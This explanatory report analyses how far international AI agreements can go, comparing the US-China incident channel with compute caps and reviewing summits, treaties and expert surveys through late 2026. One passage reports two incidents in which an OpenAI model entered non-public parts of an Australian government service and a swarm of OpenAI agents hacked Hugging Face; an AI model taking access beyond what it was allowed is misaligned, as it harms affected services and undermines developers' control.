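# How much international agreement on AI is achievable: expert forecasts and the gap between simple and difficult agreements

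## What makes an agreement on AI simple or difficult?

Agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are commitments between governments about how they will develop, test or use the technology. Governments have signed many statements of principle since 2019. Researchers and campaigners have proposed treaties that would limit the development of the most capable systems and have inspectors check compliance, but no government has accepted one. Experts disagree about how far governments, especially those of the United States and China, can move from statements of principle towards such limits. The two countries are competing to lead the field.

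On 19 November 2026, US President Donald Trump told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, China, that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping the same day, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's name for AI in general since September 2026. Researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI that is far better than humans at nearly all mental work.

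The two positions are more compatible than they first appear. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the military understanding. Neither government wants software to start a war on its own, so both give up little by promising that a person will approve major operations. They would give up more by accepting international control over AI development, because that is what they are competing over.

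### Depth, participation, verification and enforcement

The depth of an agreement is how much it changes what states do, compared with what they would have done without it. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed at a September summit in Washington to set up a warning line for AI incidents. It also reports that, days earlier, Trump wrote of AI that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China's position was the same. If both leaders meant to leave the technology alone, their agreement suggests that they did not expect the warning line to change much.

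An agreement's depth, or how much it changes what states do, is separate from its legal form. A binding commitment creates obligations under international law, usually through a treaty that states ratify. A non-binding commitment is a political promise that a government can drop without breaking the law. A binding treaty can still be shallow, because states can write one that requires only what they already do.

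Three other terms describe what an agreement needs to work. Participation refers to which states must join, verification to how each party checks that the others comply, and enforcement to what happens to a party caught breaking the agreement. A simple agreement needs little of any of these, because it mostly commits states to things they would do anyway and gives them little to gain by cheating. A difficult agreement requires states to give up something they value, and each is tempted to cheat.

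### Frontier AI, compute and the two leading states

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Developers train these systems on specialised chips, which perform an enormous number of calculations to adjust a model until it does its tasks well. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. The compute used in a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so most proposed treaties would regulate development above a set amount of compute, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found in its review of such proposals.

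The United States and China make the world's most powerful models, with China slightly behind, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A limit that both accepted would cover most frontier development. If only one accepted, it would hold back its own companies while its rival carried on. Each has a reason to refuse a cap at today's level, which would prevent the United States from extending its lead and China from catching up. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and in the week of the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, as AsiaOne reported. Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it catching up.

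### Five kinds of agreement

The easiest agreement to reach is a shared statement. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including India, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Hindustan Times described in *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. The signatories want closer cooperation on sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and secure supply chains. They were already partners, and a government that did nothing after signing would lose little except some credibility.

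Exchanging information and warnings goes further, because an honest warning reveals something about the sender's own systems. In September 2026, for example, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel, a direct line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The two governments announced it in different terms. The White House fact sheet quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) refers to "SI incidents" and reports that the leaders agreed to use that term. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), China's own announcement, refers only to "artificial intelligence".

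A rule for one narrow use of AI governs conduct directly. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is an example, if it amounts to a rule. Its specific wording comes from Bessent. In the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", but the quoted words don't mention military decisions. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

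Common testing standards are harder still to agree on. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange is an early form of a standard. Under a full standard, both countries would run agreed tests and draw the same conclusions from the results, which the science does not yet support. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a test question can shift a model's score considerably, and that nobody can list in advance every dangerous ability worth testing for. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that cannot answer biology questions is probably no help in making a bioweapon, but one that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. Two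 rivals could therefore run the same test, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release, and that disagreement matters more once a bad result blocks a product.

A binding limit on AI development, with inspection, is at the difficult end of the range. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that sets a compute threshold and puts any development above it under close oversight. Auditors would examine the models, the developer's information security and how the developer is managed. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would have authority to pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Some of the plans they review go further. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, for example, would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit it above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

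This ranking holds only for typical cases. A ban on a weapon that an army already relies on would be harder to agree on than a loose testing standard, even though the ban covers only one use of AI.

### An incident channel and a compute cap compared

The incident channel and a cap on training compute are far apart in that ranking. Five questions explain the difference: what each side gives up, what a side gains by cheating, whether others would notice a breach, who must join, and whether either side can undo the deal.

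The channel requires each government to give up some secrecy and risk some embarrassment, but no developer has to slow down. A cap would make companies in both countries abandon their largest planned training runs and any commercial or military advantage those runs might have brought. Trump made the same distinction in September, when he agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times.

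A government cheats on the channel by keeping quiet about an accident. This saves face, but the other side may discover the event and take it for an attack, which is the danger the channel exists to reduce. Cheating on a cap brings a much larger gain. A state that secretly trained a larger model would pull ahead of a rival that kept its word, and the more faithfully the rival complied, the bigger the gain would be.

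Breaches of the warning channel may be harder to detect than breaches of a cap on training, even though the channel is the simpler agreement. If a government doesn't send a warning, others will find out only if they learn of the incident some other way. Training, by contrast, needs physical equipment from a concentrated supply chain. Scholefield and colleagues quote an earlier paper's description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", which means that outsiders can find it, suppliers can withhold it and inspectors can count it. The channel can survive poor detection because any one breach matters little, but a cap could not, since one large undetected breach might defeat its purpose.

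A forbidden training run would be easier to detect under a higher compute cap, and the proposals in the review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose that one advanced chip, such as Nvidia's H200, sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training. A single chip would then reach 10²¹ FLOP in about a month. To reach 10²⁵ in the same time, a developer would need some 10,000 chips, and suppliers, power companies or foreign intelligence services might notice a purchase of that size. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only a model's initial training or its later refinement and use as well. If a treaty counted only initial training, a developer could stay under the cap and use more compute afterwards.

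The channel needs only two governments. A cap needs both of them and every other country where a developer could find enough chips to exceed it, so a lower cap requires more countries. The American restrictions of November 2026 extend to data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power, which shows that developers can train their models outside their own country. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called the absence of global rules an enormous risk and urged an international framework, according to 24hod.sk's *Trump odmieta medzinárodné regulácie AI. Bojí sa, že ohrozia jeho superinteligenciu* (2026). But a framework without the United States would leave out the leading developers, however many other countries joined.

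The list of necessary members would probably grow, too. As programmers find more efficient methods, the same capability takes less compute, so a fixed cap gradually allows more capable models. Under one proposal in the review, governments would meet at least once a year in Geneva to revise the cap, and other researchers suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. Each reduction would extend the rules to smaller developers and possibly to new countries. A warning line does not require governments to keep renegotiating a number.

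If the channel proves unhelpful, either government can stop using it and be back where it started. A state can also legally leave a cap with ease, but if it complied while its rival cheated, withdrawing won't recover the lost time. The rival's breach may be impossible to reverse, because a developer can copy the file of a trained model and no inspector could be certain of finding every copy.

### The threshold inside the warning channel

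Judged by those five questions, the incident channel looks simple, and the governments agreed to it quickly. Bessent described the US proposal to reporters on 20 September 2026, and within a week both sides had announced an agreement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the Chinese statement was a single page, light on details. The brevity probably helped the two sides agree, because they had not publicly settled what either must report.

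By mid-November, public statements still did not specify what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical accident as an attack.

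Two events in 2026 show how the definition affects which incidents the United States would report to China. In June, a model that the American company OpenAI was training and evaluating internally entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. The United States could plausibly have stayed silent about both events if the test is a threat to national security, the formula Bessent used in September, but both would count if the test is that a developer lost control of its system.

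The broader test would make the channel far more useful but also far less simple. A government would have to learn promptly of failures inside private laboratories and then describe them to its main rival, which would reveal something about what the newest models can do. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggested that the channel might carry warnings of rogue AI anywhere in the world and notice of any autonomous action that could be mistaken for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, thinks cooperation could begin with non-sensitive technical information but warns that distrust could hinder even that. A strict duty to report would bring back the problems of a compute cap on a smaller scale, because each government would have to give up something valuable, would have a reason to hide it, and would need to check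 that the other was complying.

The military understanding has a similar gap. Bessent said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", but the reports of the meeting do not define "major". A commander who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is literally involved, but two armed forces could disagree for years about whether that satisfies the rule.

### Three expectations

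Some experts expect only simple agreements, because governments that distrust each other will not give up an advantage on the basis of a promise. Others, including George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group, see simple agreements as steps towards difficult ones. Chen told The Straits Times that substance would come only after mutual trust. Still others think that a danger both governments recognise could lead to difficult agreements without a long series of smaller ones first.

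## What have governments agreed on, and where did they stop?

On 1 November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in England. It warned that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to study the dangers together, develop their own policies in response and keep meeting. They took on no legal obligations and did not name any ability that would make a model too dangerous to build.

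At the same summit, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading developers that states should help test new models before release. This was the first arrangement to deal with actual products, and it did not include China, one of the two leading countries in AI.

### The first talks between Washington and Beijing

Two weeks after Bletchley, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the US president, met in Woodside, California, and authorised direct talks on AI. The talks, held in Switzerland in May 2024, went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes of discussing AI that escapes human control. The Chinese officials dismissed the concern as academic and quickly turned to US export controls on chips, which they saw as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally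 sees any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap".

The two governments made more progress six months later on a much narrower subject. At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House added that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, and the Chinese government's summary repeated the position, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. Both sides had therefore put the same promise in writing, but neither had accepted a legal duty or any inspection.

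The Los Angeles Times describes the promise as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the White House wording covers only the decision to use them. A government could keep the promise and still use AI to sort radar signals or rank threats for the person who decides. Sullivan called the accord "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue. The administration showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when alarm over Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, revived the idea of talks.

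### Who signed at the later summits

The countries that had met at Bletchley gathered again in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work towards shared thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, separately made voluntary promises to publish safety frameworks, in which each company would set its own thresholds.

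At a summit in Paris in February 2025, some 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that contained little about catastrophic risks. The United States did not sign, and Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The United Kingdom also refused, but because it thought the statement was too vague about global governance and didn't address national security enough.

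Two summits in February 2026 again had different results. At the first, on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles for responsible use, and the United States and China both declined. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi later that month, the two countries joined more than 80 others in a voluntary declaration on the benefits and trustworthiness of AI. But the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

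The most governments joined when the text required the least of them, as at Bletchley and New Delhi. Fewer joined when it covered thresholds or their armed forces. But the United States refused to sign the Paris statement even though it would have imposed no obligations. The Trump administration, three weeks into its term, mainly wanted to show that it had broken with Biden's approach.

### The Council of Europe convention and the UN bodies

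One binding treaty on AI exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The first signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union. China has not signed. Governments that sign take on the convention's main duties only if they also ratify it, and the convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members.

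Parties to the convention must assess how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must offer remedies to people whose rights the systems violate. These duties apply in full to public authorities, but each party may choose how to address the risks from private companies. The convention excludes national defence and most research and development, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It is legally the strongest of the agreements reviewed here, but it does not limit frontier development, because a state could ratify it and still let its companies train models of any size.

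The United Nations has taken the opposite approach, including nearly every country but imposing no obligations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern it. The resolution scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body deals with military AI, and the panel may not prescribe policy. Even so, when the General Assembly voted to appoint the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

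China supports the UN bodies and wants the UN to be the main forum for rules on AI. It gives up little by doing so, because neither the panel nor the Dialogue can restrict a Chinese developer, and it wins favour with countries annoyed by the US position. Asia Times (2026) reported that China also formed its own AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

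### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed weapons that pick and attack targets without a human decision for more than a decade, and in 2026 these talks came closer to binding rules than any others on AI. The talks fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. A group of government experts worked on the subject for three years and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument.

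The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. The talks ended in a compromise.

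Under that compromise, government experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding one concluded by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

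The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Some observers and former officers therefore suggest a process outside the convention, where the countries that want binding rules could write them without waiting for the rest. But the United States, Russia and Israel, which are among the states whose weapons the rules are meant to restrain, could stay out.

### The Beijing and Washington summits of 2026

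Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that before the first meeting, in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, a senior US official told reporters the White House wanted "a channel of communication" on AI but had not settled its form. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the two leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". This general framework was the summit's main product. The summit also opened the way to further talks on AI, and Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, described it as bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue.

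Asia Times reported that officials planned the dialogue over the summer, with the risks of frontier models and intellectual property protection at the top of the agenda. Each subject suited one side better. The US government had accused Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models, while Chinese commentators described the American request for talks as a sign that the United States feared losing its lead.

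The Washington summit in late September produced the first concrete arrangements. The White House fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls on int'l waterways*, 2026). It also announced the incident channel. Both governments said they would speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Some observers compared the incident channel with the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

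The two governments were far more specific about trade. They agreed on lower tariffs for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. Figures like these let outsiders check whether each government keeps its promises. By late November, China was on track to meet its soybean pledge for the year but had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it had promised, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Nobody could track progress on AI this way, because the only figure in the AI part of the American announcement was the date of the next exchange.

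Between the May and September summits, the White House changed its wording from "fairness and reciprocity" to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Xi used the same three terms in Shenzhen. The added word does not commit Washington to anything, but it suggests that the two sides were working on a shared text. The name of the technology is less settled. The White House reported in September that both leaders had agreed on the name "super intelligence", but China's account of the Shenzhen meeting still used "artificial intelligence".

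### What the two sides reported from Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations before the third meeting. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides would exchange testing methods and best practices "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (The Straits Times). Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on a day that also included a summit with Russian President Vladimir Putin.

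The Chinese government published its account that evening. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for human control and for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks. The account presents both as Xi's view and reports no reply from Trump. It does report that the two sides jointly decided on another matter, an action plan for the relationship of strategic stability, which they will draw up. It does not mention military decisions or model testing.

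Bessent made the military understanding public a day later, in an interview with CNBC. No written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is therefore less firmly established than the 2024 nuclear promise, which both governments included in their written accounts, although its subject is broader. In a dispute over a particular operation, each side could remember a different promise.

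Keeping the promise could also put a military at a disadvantage in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Requiring a person to approve each major step slows those decisions down. Liao still supports the idea because commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends.

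Bessent's interview appeared on 20 November, in the last hours of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The United States opposed binding rules on such weapons in the same week that it promised China it would keep humans involved in major military operations. The two positions are compatible because the promise covers much less than binding rules would. A drone that chooses its own target in a small engagement might violate the rules that campaigners want without counting as a "major" action under the understanding with China. The promise also has no text that a court or another government could apply.

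That week, Trump spoke both against controlling AI and in favor of some safety measures. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he rejected "globalist regulation" and vowed not to allow "anything to control or stifle" AI. He also called AI "almost completely good" but said that people had to watch its "bad elements". After the summit, he told a Fox News reporter that the United States and China both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). At a press conference on 20 November, he spoke of joint safeguards with China and added, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026).

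The most likely interpretation is that Trump rejects rules made by an international body but would consider rules that the United States and China negotiate with each other, provided they don't slow American companies. That leaves room for more warnings, more talks and perhaps shared safety practices, but very little for a cap on training.

### Chip controls and the refusal to slow down

While the leaders talked about cooperation, the United States was making it harder for China to develop frontier models. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times (2026) reported. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* notes that a rule tightening restrictions on China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the two presidents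 met. Beijing's account of the meeting did not mention chips. The Trump administration was also considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

These controls limit AI development, but the United States imposes them on China. China gets nothing in return for having fewer chips, and the United States accepts no matching limit on itself. At the press conference, Trump said that the restrictions would stay, though the United States might sell older chips, and that American companies would not be allowed to build data centres overseas. He also conceded that China would develop its own chips if it could not buy American ones. AsiaOne reported a similar remark from Bessent, who said that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced chip it can buy under licence, because it was building its own industry.

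Beijing has not offered to slow down either. The most direct statement of its position comes second-hand from Trump, who wrote in September that China shared his wish to leave the technology where it was. Chinese conduct fits that account. The Chinese delegation in Switzerland treated limits as a way of holding the country back, and Chinese commentators argued in the summer of 2026 that further American curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Xi's formula of "human control" concerns who gives orders to an AI system, not how powerful the system may become, so China can repeat it at every summit and still build larger models.

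China takes a similar position on nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen, it joined the United States and Russia in declaring that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising talks on reducing nuclear risks. It has not agreed to negotiate three-way limits, and Global Times argued that such negotiations would be unfair and unrealistic while China's arsenal is far smaller than the other two countries' arsenals. China is behind in AI too. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Swiss talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese AI developers feel short of compute and that some have said they may never catch up with their American competitors.

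### After Shenzhen

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), so there was no result to report in early December. Trade may take up much of the meeting. The two sides have yet to complete their tariff cuts, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

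The table below sorts the main items into the five kinds of agreement, from easiest to hardest to reach. The Council of Europe convention fits none of them neatly, but it is listed with the rules on use because it governs what public authorities do with AI, although it covers many uses at once.

| Kind of agreement | Item | Who joined | Legal force | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared statement | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Not binding | Any limit on models |
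| Shared statement | Paris statement, 2025 | Some 60 countries, including China; the US and UK refused | Not binding | Most catastrophic risks |
| Shared statement | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Not binding | Any required action |
| Shared statement | San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | The US and nine partners | Not binding | China |
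| Information and warnings | Swiss talks, 2024 | The US and China | No agreement | Everything proposed |
| Information and warnings | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | UN members; the US opposed the panel's appointment | No duties to limit AI | Military AI; power to set rules |
| Information and warnings | SI Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The US and China | Political promise | A public definition of an incident |
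| Rule on use | Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signatories include the US, UK and EU, but not China | Binding on parties once in force | Defence and most research |
| Rule on use | Nuclear understanding, November 2024 | The US and China | Political promise in both written accounts | Inspection; other uses of AI in nuclear forces |
| Rule on use | Military understanding, November 2026 | The US and China, according to Bessent | Oral promise | A text; a definition of "major" |
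| Rule on use | Autonomous weapons mandate, November 2026 | 128 parties, by consensus | Talks until 2028; legal form undecided | Any rule so far |
| Common testing standard | Testing arrangement at Bletchley, 2023 | Some governments and companies, without China | Voluntary | Agreed pass marks |
| Common testing standard | Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Not binding | The thresholds themselves |
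| Binding limit with inspection | None | No government | None | The whole category |

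## What do experts and forecasters expect?

Experts who gave their views in 2026 mostly expect governments to keep talking about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but not to accept common rules that anyone enforces. Few give probabilities. In 2025, a small group of forecasters gave the United States and China about a one-in-six chance of joining a treaty on AI development by 2030, and such a treaty could be much weaker than a limit checked by inspections.

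### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026. It received 362 responses, of which 237 covered every section and 119 only the first two. Respondents used a slider to show how coherent they expected international AI governance to be in 2035, on a scale from all major countries following common rules with enforcement to each running its own competing system.

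Most respondents expected an outcome close to the fragmented end of the scale. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a mean score of 32 and a median of 29, where 100 means full coherence. More than 80 percent chose a score below 50, and 52 percent chose one below 30. The survey form put full coherence at zero, so the published scores reverse the original scale.

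The slider combined how many countries take part, whether their rules match and whether anyone enforces them, so a score of 29 does not mean a 29 percent chance of coherent rules. Someone could have chosen 30 because they expected a strict deal between Washington and Beijing that no other country joined, or because they expected nearly every country to sign a promise that nobody enforced. Respondents were clearly pessimistic about common, enforced rules, but their scores don't measure how deep an agreement they thought possible.

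CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, also asked about an agreement much closer to the difficult kind. Respondents rated, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", how likely it is that a multilateral treaty on frontier AI will be in force by 2035, with binding obligations and with verification or enforcement beyond voluntary reporting. For comparison, the questionnaire cited the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

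CFR's written results don't break down those answers, although this was the survey question closest to the subject of a verified limit. The low coherence scores suggest that most respondents thought such a treaty unlikely, but the two questions are not equivalent. A treaty among European states alone would satisfy the wording, yet it would leave the world's rules fragmented and exclude both leading developers.

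Respondents were divided on how many countries an agreement would need to include. About 46 percent expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54 percent expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Only 10 percent chose a score near the middle. If the larger group is right, a deal between the United States and China could start to lose its value within a decade, because other developers could exceed the limits the two had accepted.

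### Who answered CFR's questions

CFR emailed the survey to its own members and those of the Council of Councils, a network of foreign policy institutes that CFR set up. Brandt and Segal present the results as expert expectations, not as a representative sample. Of the respondents who gave details about themselves, 73 percent rated their knowledge of international relations at four or five out of five, but only 39 percent rated their knowledge of technical developments in AI that highly.

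About 84 percent of respondents were based in North America and 3 percent, or about seven people, in East Asia and the Pacific. The survey therefore mainly reflects what people in North America expect, including from China. It offers almost no evidence about expectations in Beijing, although any serious limit would need China's consent.

The respondents were also fairly old, with 41 percent aged 65 or over. Only 32 percent of that group expected frontier AI to stay in a few hands, compared with 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49. Giving the three main age groups equal weight would raise the overall share only slightly, from 46 to about 49 percent. Brandt and Segal do not break down the governance answers by age.

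The survey closed three months before the Washington summit, so respondents could not take the incident channel into account. It is hard to know whether the channel would have raised their scores.

### Accidents, conflict and the route to a binding deal

CFR also asked how various events would change respondents' estimates if they happened within three years. More than 70 percent thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, while 9 percent expected little effect. Respondents were more divided on mass protests against AI, with 44 percent expecting them to make governance more coherent and 35 percent expecting little effect.

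Brandt and Segal write in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, their shorter account of the results, that more than 70 percent of respondents consider an accident "the most likely trigger for change". But CFR asked how much an accident would matter if one occurred, not how likely one was or whether something else was more likely to bring change. More than 70 percent also thought that a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, which does not show that they expected one.

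The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a group of AI experts who answer forecasting questions in repeated waves. Superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the May and June 2026 wave. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent.

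Both groups gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2035. Multiplying this by the chance of the event happening by 2050 gives roughly a one in three chance by 2035. This is only a rough guide to the likelihood of the accident CFR had in mind, which had to have international repercussions. A failure that killed 50 people in one country's hospitals would meet the panel's definition, but foreign governments might treat it as a domestic matter.

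About 53 percent of CFR's respondents thought that a military conflict or acute crisis between the United States and China would fragment governance further. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036*, 70 percent of respondents expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within a decade, up from 50 percent two years earlier. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* reports that the survey reached 447 people from 72 countries in November and December 2025, and that roughly half were US citizens. The 70 percent figure is the share of respondents who expected an attack, not the probability of war. Still, the two surveys together suggest that many strategists expect the kind of crisis that would make agreement harder.

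The danger is greater because a plurality of CFR's respondents thought a binding framework would most probably grow out of a deal between Washington and Beijing. The other options included the European Union, the United Nations and a private initiative that states later adopted. The question began "if a binding multilateral AI governance framework emerges", so even the most doubtful respondent had to choose a route. Brandt and Segal call a US-Chinese deal a dim prospect and note that it would leave out most of the world. A respondent could consistently think that such a deal was the most likely route to a binding framework and that neither government would take it.

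### What American security professionals want

One survey asked people who work on national security what governments should do, rather than what they will do. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, collected 111 responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87 percent of the respondents worked or had worked for the US government. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 10 percent were opposed, and 17 percent were unsure. Most of the others gave conditional support. Some doubted that anyone could design or enforce such agreements, and some wanted non-binding norms first.

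Support fell as the proposed rules came closer to ordinary military operations. About 96 percent agreed that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, a promise that would hardly restrict armies and that the American and Chinese presidents had already made in 2024. Support was 70 percent for a rule against AI starting military actions that could escalate into a war between states, and 56 percent for a rule against lethal weapons that act without human authorisation.

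When the same people rated six ways of reducing catastrophic risks from AI, international coordination came last. About three-quarters thought testing models would be effective, compared with 44 percent for coordination. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 72 percent of the 42 nuclear and weapons specialists who answered extra questions wanted confidence-building measures on AI, which let rivals reassure each other without giving up any weapons. One example is sharing information about AI's role in nuclear command systems.

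A majority of these officials and experts would like their government to try for an agreement, though most of them doubt it would do much good. A US president who wanted a deal on AI weapons might find support inside the security establishment, but the survey includes no forecast of whether a president will want one or whether China would accept.

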